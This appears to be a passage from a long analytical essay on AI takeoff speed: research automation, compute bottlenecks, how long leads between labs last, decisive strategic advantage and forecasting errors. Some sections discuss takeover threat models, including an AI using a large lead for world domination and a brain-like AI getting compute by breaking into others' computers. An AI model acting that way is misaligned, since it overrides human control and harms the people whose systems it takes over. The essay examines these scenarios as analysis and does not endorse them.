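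Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled how AI progress would speed up if AI systems automated AI research. The result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and how far algorithms are from their physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity is ten years of progress, but in this scenario the progress would come from a rapid series of small improvements.

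The main objection is that AI systems that do research would need computing power to test their ideas, and a million new ones would have to share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more compute. Research output rises 266-fold if the two are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), but only doubles if they are complements (an elasticity of 0.5). In the second case, even unlimited labour could not raise output further.

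Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in their "frontier experiments" model, which accounts for the size of the leading models.

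The two models give different results because they use different definitions of an experiment. Suppose a company's compute grows 100-fold, but training a leading AI model also takes 100 times as much compute. Experimental compute then rises 100-fold in the baseline model but stays the same in the other, because the company can run only as many full-sized experiments as before. Calculation also became cheaper during that decade while full-sized experiments became more expensive, so the same purchases can look like substitution in one model and complementarity in the other. Data from four companies aren't enough to show which model is right.

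Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This is true if researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, which takes less compute every year, but not if they always have to test ideas at the largest scale anyone uses. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the real situation is between these two cases, since his team could see the transformer's steeper slope in small runs, but its large gains came only with much more compute.

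Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this second problem, in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they need more compute than is available. AI researchers could then invent excellent methods that add nothing to capability until someone builds the computers to run them.

### The last tasks left to people

A sudden change is more plausible when people stop being needed. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. If people do a hundredth, it can go at most 100 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which reports that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

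Automating the last task done by humans might therefore speed up research more than all the earlier automation did. But at first it would change how fast AI improves rather than how capable it is.

The change may also be gradual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that each 1% improvement in technology cuts the share of tasks only people can do by a fixed percentage of its current value. If each doubling of the technology halves that share, it falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5% without ever reaching zero. The speed limit then rises from 10 to 20 to 40, which is a large increase but not a sudden one. The model leaves out compute shortages, which would slow the change further.

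### What AI companies say about themselves

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Its scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

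These figures are self-reported, and Claude produced many of the judgements behind them. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories, 378 at the most detailed level, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded how automated it was. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

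The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also makes the change look more sudden than it probably was. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, a large number of them could move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

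Companies have a commercial reason to make such claims, but some of their researchers find the same trend alarming. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay at about the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into a test. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, which makes *r* about 1, and estimated that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% more efficiency. The loop would therefore sustain itself if a one-point gain made research at least 15% more productive.

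Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%. Staff at Anthropic had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was near zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The authors thought the staff had probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may have been lower. But they also thought it was rising and did not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

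The Indian Express reported that by autumn, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the new model scored about 11 points higher than Mythos 5 on Epoch's index, roughly the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, reported productivity rose by only about 6% per point. Even a gain this large can therefore be too small to create a self-sustaining loop.

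METR's findings seem to suggest the opposite. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR then estimated that progress by October was 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, other causes alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

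Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research, because AI researchers do not directly supply more chips. Suppose training compute keeps growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3x a year. For effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would have to grow about 28x a year, which is about three times its old pace on that scale.

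Both METR and Cunningham's team could be right, because progress can accelerate when a company puts more resources into AI research, even if the loop would fade without them. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less and can't grow that much again. Some of the recent acceleration may come from this one-time shift. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

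### Refinements or a new architecture?

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check with little compute, such as making a model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. This could produce what they call "growth spurts". Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and the spurt ends unless AI can improve the other part too.

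The evidence about AI's research judgement is mixed. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

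About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They aren't equivalent to 30,000 independent research teams, since copies of one model may all dismiss the same promising idea. But agents could patiently retest ideas that people had abandoned. A good target would be a method that does badly in small runs but improves faster with scale, because finding one depends more on running many routine tests at several sizes than on genius.

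If AI speeds up only refinements, future jumps will stand out less. The transformer's estimated 77-fold gain equaled about four years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. If refinements made algorithms improve three times as fast, the same gain would equal about 16 months of progress. If AI also found a major architecture about once a year instead of once a decade, people would begin to treat such jumps as part of the trend.

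More worryingly, agents working on narrow problems could find something with much broader effects. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating the model while people use it. Shulman called an algorithmic leap during an acceleration a "separate, additional miracle", but it would be less of a coincidence if the acceleration came from thousands of agents looking for better algorithms. Nobody has shown that agents can find an algorithm of this kind.

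### What outsiders would see

METR's reviewers saw much that the public can't. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This reason is sensible, but it also means that Anthropic would probably keep an important new algorithm out of such a report. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering, for which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation.

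METR published some of its reasoning about breakthroughs. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a major discovery, a hiring spree or a large new dataset might have started the acceleration, but none of them could explain why it lasted so long. This favours a gradual process inside Anthropic, though outsiders can't check it.

More data might not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that people interpret the same evidence through different assumptions about how AI research works. It may therefore be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

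A company can also make gradual progress look sudden by withholding models from the public. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a company that releases a model every two months shows the public just under four months' worth of progress at the old pace each time. If it releases nothing for six months, the next model brings more than eleven months' worth at once, although the company's own researchers saw the progress happen gradually.

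## How much influence would a breakthrough give its developer?

A company that keeps a new model to itself can use it before anyone else has anything as good. The influence this gives it depends on how far ahead the company is and how long it stays ahead.

If a laboratory found a method worth two years of progress at the usual pace, its rivals might need four months to copy it. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the laboratory would immediately move about 28 points ahead. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out more than a year apart. After four months the rivals would have the method too, and the laboratory would lead only by whatever it had added in the meantime.

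People who follow AI competition could easily misjudge such a lead. scaling01's newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level). The day after the jump, the backward-looking gap is only one day, because the laboratory was level with its rivals until then. Three months later it is three months, even though the rivals have nearly finished copying the breakthrough. Published estimates usually measure the backward-looking gap, so they are a poor guide to a lead that has just opened.

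### What could anyone do in four months?

A developer can do a great deal with software in four months, but it can't build a chip factory or an army. Anthropic let partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the public had access to the model. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. Someone with the same lead and worse intentions could have kept the vulnerabilities secret and exploited them.

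In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks (one whose weights anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That lag gave defenders a head start. But Epoch's researchers used the open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start in finding bugs therefore helps only if the fixes also reach users in time.

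Even a huge lead that lasts for years may not give its owner control of the world. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, and the Soviet Union took four years to build its own. The United States did not seriously try to conquer the world during those years. It had few bombs at first, and its citizens wanted their soldiers home.

### Decisive strategic advantage

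In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He thought the leading project's chance of gaining one depended largely on whether it would finish its takeoff before the next project began. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a two-month takeoff before the rival started, but would still be in the middle of a three-year takeoff when the rival began its own. Bostrom noted that leaders in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead, so he expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner and a slow one to produce several competitors.

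The lead must also be in something that brings power, such as weapons, hacking, persuasion or research. It must last until the leader has turned it into control over people and resources, and rivals must be unable to stop the leader by joining forces. Finally, somebody must be willing to use the lead. Bostrom thought an AI might hesitate less than a human organisation, whose members disagree and fear failure. Karnofsky had worried in 2011 about an unscrupulous human owner, who might not hesitate either.

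Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to leave several powerful actors. A commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI, and competitors would have time to catch up. The balance of power would then change less, and the outcome would depend less on any single AI. They are unsure whether having many powerful actors is better overall.

### Can steady progress do the same?

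Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could gain such an advantage without any sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

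A project can pull ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, it can use everybody's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose a leader has 12 ideas a year, nine rivals have 10 each, and all of them publish half. After a year the leader can use 57 ideas (51 public and six secret) and each rival can use 56. The leader is ahead despite producing less than an eighth of the field's ideas, but its lead is only one idea, and a rival that gains 56 a year gains one in about a week.

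This is close to a flaw that Kokotajlo later found in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company's secret ideas put it three years ahead and the whole field then starts moving ten times as fast, the same ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need ten times as many secret ideas. He withdrew the original argument, though he still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

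A breakthrough avoids this difficulty because it supplies years' worth of progress at once. If rivals can't copy it quickly, it is a more plausible route to a decisive advantage than slowly collecting secrets.

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government from inside without fighting it, for example by lobbying with AI's help. Many small groups have taken over large states. If Kokotajlo is right, a company's lead over its own government can matter as much as its lead over other companies.

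### Who gets a new ability first?

A better algorithm can give more people access to an ability and also strengthen the leading developer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 because algorithms improved and chips got cheaper. More people could then afford to train that classifier, and anyone who still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

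Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with present methods, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and nobody's training budget changes:

| Developer | Budget | Normal wait | Wait after a shared 50-fold breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 months | None |
| Smaller company | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 years | None |
| Individual | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 6.9 years | 3.4 years |

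If everybody learns the method, the laboratory and the smaller company gain the ability on the same day, apart from training time. The laboratory also gains abilities that the company can't reach, because it still has ten times the compute. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, the company still has to wait 2.7 years.

The performance effect matters less where extra quality is useless. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else has caught up. The effect matters more in direct contests such as financial trading, where Pilz and colleagues note that a slightly better system can take most of the profits. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead if it has built its AI into products that are hard to switch away from. Even a lead of a few months can therefore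 bring lasting commercial influence, though far less than world domination.

Some abilities are dangerous even when someone far behind the leader has them. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable biological model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A developer with a large lead would then have more power than anyone else but still be unable to protect people from those who copied it later.

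### How quickly have rivals caught up?

The first reasoning models are the best recent test. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than OpenAI's first reasoning models from September but three points lower than the full o1, released in December. Epoch's rough guess is that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute.

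OpenAI's real lead was probably longer than four months. Press reports in November 2023 described a promising OpenAI project called Q*. If Q* was the method behind o1, OpenAI had at least an early version of it 14 months before R1.

Copying a method also doesn't put a rival ahead. By Epoch AI's calculations, OpenAI's reasoning models held the highest score on the index for 194 days, o1-mini for the first 96 and o1 for the next 98. They led until late March 2025, well after DeepSeek had copied the approach. The lead didn't give OpenAI anything close to control over its rivals, but the jump was worth less than a year of progress, so this is weak evidence of how much influence a much larger jump would give.

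Leads have usually been shorter than that. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. This count exaggerates how often companies overtook each other, because a company sometimes replaced its own model and because Epoch AI counts a new leader even when the difference is too small to be reliable.

Open-weight models are a harder test of the idea that leads are short, since many of their developers have much less compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. For each day since the start of 2026, Epoch measured the time back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted the leading model as clearly better if the open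 model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

The average difference in scores between open and closed models was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers of open models train more specifically for well-known tests. The comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models, which are sometimes a company's best.

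A country's lag can differ from a company's. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). However, those benchmarks may not measure the cyber abilities Amodei meant.

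Based on these cases, it is reasonable to expect the developer of a method like o1's to keep a lead of roughly four months to a year after releasing it. Rivals already had similar models, chips and skills when o1 appeared, but they could take much longer to copy something they had never tried to build.

### What would make the lead longer?

Secrecy helps most if few people know the method. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If 50 people know a method and each has a 1% chance per month of taking it to a rival, the chance that the method stays inside the company for four months is only 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). If five people know it, the chance is 82%. These odds are only illustrative. Even after a leak, a rival may need months to use the method. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet bomb still came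 four years after the American one.

A company can extend its lead by using a model internally before releasing it. If it waits three months and rivals need four months after the release to match the model, it is the only company with that capability for seven months. Rivals also can't train on the model's outputs until they have access to it. The company gives up income while it waits, but investors may be willing to cover the loss. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind had gone years without making a profit.

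A shortage of chips can also keep rivals from catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together. Even if such rivals understood a new method on the day of its release, they might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. The barrier is higher for innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used. But scarce chips mainly protect the few richest companies, such as OpenAI and Google, from everyone else, not from each other.

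A developer could widen its lead by using AI for research while rivals try to copy its breakthrough. If AI makes the leader's progress 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, while rivals continue at the old pace, the leader gains an extra 3.6 months of progress in four months. It would then still be ahead after rivals had copied the breakthrough. This advantage would be smaller if rivals had similar AI.

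### What would make it shorter?

As soon as a company shows that a new approach works, rivals can put more people on it without worrying that it might be impossible. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

A rival may also find the method independently. If three rivals are working along the same lines, each with a constant daily chance of success and an average wait of one year, the first of them will succeed after about four months on average. Leads are therefore shorter in popular areas of research. A developer's lead is much better protected when nobody else believes in its approach, as Yudkowsky argued when he wrote about secrets.

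Distillation lets rivals copy some abilities without understanding how the developer produced them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies perform worse. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

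Epoch's Anson Ho guesses that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold difference in compute, but probably not all of it. He is sceptical that copying other companies' methods would make up for the rest, because large companies copy small ones too and can offer researchers higher salaries. He makes a partial exception for big breakthroughs like reasoning models, which could let a company with less compute catch up.

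Stealing the weights would be quicker than any of these because the thief wouldn't have to train anything, but they would still need enough chips to run the model at scale. Over time, secrecy matters less because the same ability becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A company that stops improving its AI would therefore lose most of its advantage fairly soon.

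### A leading laboratory and an unknown team

A leading laboratory that makes a breakthrough already has chips, staff and customers, so it can train a large model with the new method within months and run many copies at once. But its competitors watch its products, hire its researchers and may be working on something similar. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which suggests that the next major idea is also more likely to come from a large laboratory.

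An unknown team can keep a secret more easily, but it would usually have to raise money or rent computers before the idea was worth much. Investors would want to see results, and a cloud company or a large laboratory might offer to buy the team. If the method outperformed existing ones only at large scale, the team might not know it had found a breakthrough.

The team behind a breakthrough would need far less help if its method worked on a gaming computer, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like AI. If each copy of the AI needed one graphics card, a team with 100 cards could run 100 copies, but a company with a million comparable chips could run a million once it learned the method. The team would have to act before larger companies learned it, unless its AI could get more processing power by making money or breaking into other people's computers. Governments and rivals would have little reason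 to watch the team, so nobody might be warned until its first public success.

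## How far would possible jumps defeat forecasts and safety plans?

People may not know when a breakthrough will come, how large it will be, who will make it or what harm will follow, but they know more about some of these than others. Big laboratories are the most likely source of the next breakthrough, for example, even though nobody can predict the month. A secret method held by an unknown team is about the hardest case to plan for. Breakthroughs threaten a safety plan only if it depends on something nobody knows. A company needs to know the date of a breakthrough if it plans to start securing its models against theft six months beforehand, but not if it has already secured them.

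### Random events and steady trends

Suppose that major breakthroughs come at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which is 39% for five years. Insurers and flood engineers routinely work with such probabilities. The date of the first breakthrough is harder to predict. There is a 10% chance that it comes within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23 years, so even a forecast of 1 to 23 years would be right only 80% of the time.

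Waiting doesn't narrow the range. After nine years without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next five is still 39%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared this kind of uncertainty to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Just before rolling the 1, the player still correctly expects to need 20 more rolls on average.

Progress along a steady trend is much easier to date. If an ability is six doublings away on some measure, and each doubling takes four to seven months, AI will reach it in two to three and a half years. A forecaster still has to allow for a breakthrough before then. If breakthroughs occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one is 18% over two years and 30% over three and a half. A breakthrough worth three doublings would bring the date forward by 12 to 21 months. The possibility of a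 jump therefore makes the expected date somewhat earlier and less certain, but the trend is still useful for estimating it.

Forecasters already assign probabilities to jumps without knowing what the breakthrough would be. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that most scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 involve a fairly large breakthrough that breaks the trend.

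The weak point in forecasting jumps is estimating how often they happen. In the past decade, AI has had perhaps one change of architecture as important as the transformer. If such events are random, one in ten years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 years to almost one every two years (a 90% interval). The chance of another within five years could be anywhere from 3% to 91%. Historical base rates for other technologies narrow this range only if one assumes that AI resembles them.

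### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's essay is about whether anyone would recognise that AGI was close. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which students answered a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. 75% of those who were alone responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

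Yudkowsky argued that no event in AI would work like an alarm. After each advance, people could reasonably say that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even the researchers might not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Everyone else knew less than they did, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the date of an invention depends on what the people on the best-informed project know.

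Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%, and within months somebody had reached about 70%. The panellist could still have been right, but Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years shouldn't be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

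He also cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation within 121 years, but a 50% chance that they could do every task within 44 years, though the two ought to be nearly the same thing. A commenter suggested that the researchers asked about occupations weren't guessing carelessly, but had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated and wanted their final answer to be later than all of those dates.

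### Rutherford and Szilard

The most famous story about a mistaken expert is about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a British scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky cites him as an expert who judged the future by how laborious the work was with the tools of the day. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was annoyed. By his own later account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. In the popular version of the story, Szilard's insight proved the world's leading expert wrong within about a day.

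But Szilard did not know which element would make his idea work, and he spent years considering the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938. Fermi's pile ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, almost twelve years after the speech. Rutherford was also right about the method he knew, because firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. Anyone who heard of Szilard's idea in 1933 would have had about a decade to prepare, but hardly anyone had heard of it, since Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

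Once there was real evidence, informed people acted on it quickly. Physicists in many countries knew about fission within weeks of its discovery, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about a possible bomb. Nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work. According to Szilard, Fermi had put the chance at about 10% (the estimate Yudkowsky cites as Fermi's 90% confidence in failure), and their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. People can have good reason to prepare for something they think probably won't happen.

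People also remember these stories because the experts were wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged that others had said flight was decades away when it really was. Forecasters can also overestimate progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the machines removed 10,000.

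A sceptic who replied to Yudkowsky's essay granted that a laboratory might already have a powerful AI in secret, but said that the lack of evidence for one still counts slightly against it. She was right if the rate of breakthroughs is uncertain. For example, someone who thinks rates of 0.03 and 0.3 a year are equally likely should give a 46% chance of a breakthrough within five years. After ten years without one, the higher rate looks much less plausible, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next five years falls to 18%. A quiet period would leave the forecast unchanged only if the rate were already known, as it is for a fair die.

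Yudkowsky expected that people would be embarrassed to call AGI imminent until very near the end, but heads of AI companies now do so openly. Experts still don't agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Still, the middle half of that distribution covers 26 years. Yudkowsky was right that no event so far has settled the matter. His argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough, because people can disagree just as easily about what gradual progress means.

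### Surprises on a smooth curve

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic noted that emergent abilities could surprise developers even when a model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly with size. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion. Researchers have since explained some of these jumps by how tests are scored, but in 2022 a developer who knew exactly how well the next model would predict text might not have known what it could do.

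Forecasters have also missed progress that needed no new leap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on questions about world events) gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI experts gave 24.6%. Gold at the Olympiad surprised both groups most; superforecasters had given it 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Reasoning models helped with that result, so it is not a clear example of a missed trend. But across all 38 settled questions, on AI and other subjects, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a program that simply extended the current trend, though the median did better than most individuals.

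The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys began after reasoning models had arrived, and experts still underestimated progress. In late 2025 they predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

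In the 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, at the slow end of recent estimates. Even at that rate, the further 1.2 doublings from 3.4 to eight hours would be complete by the autumn of 2027, but the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

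Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly all of them underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Two mistakes, neither involving an unforeseen algorithm, contributed to his low forecasts. He explains that early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread percentages, overlooking that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%.

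One group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey about that year:

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
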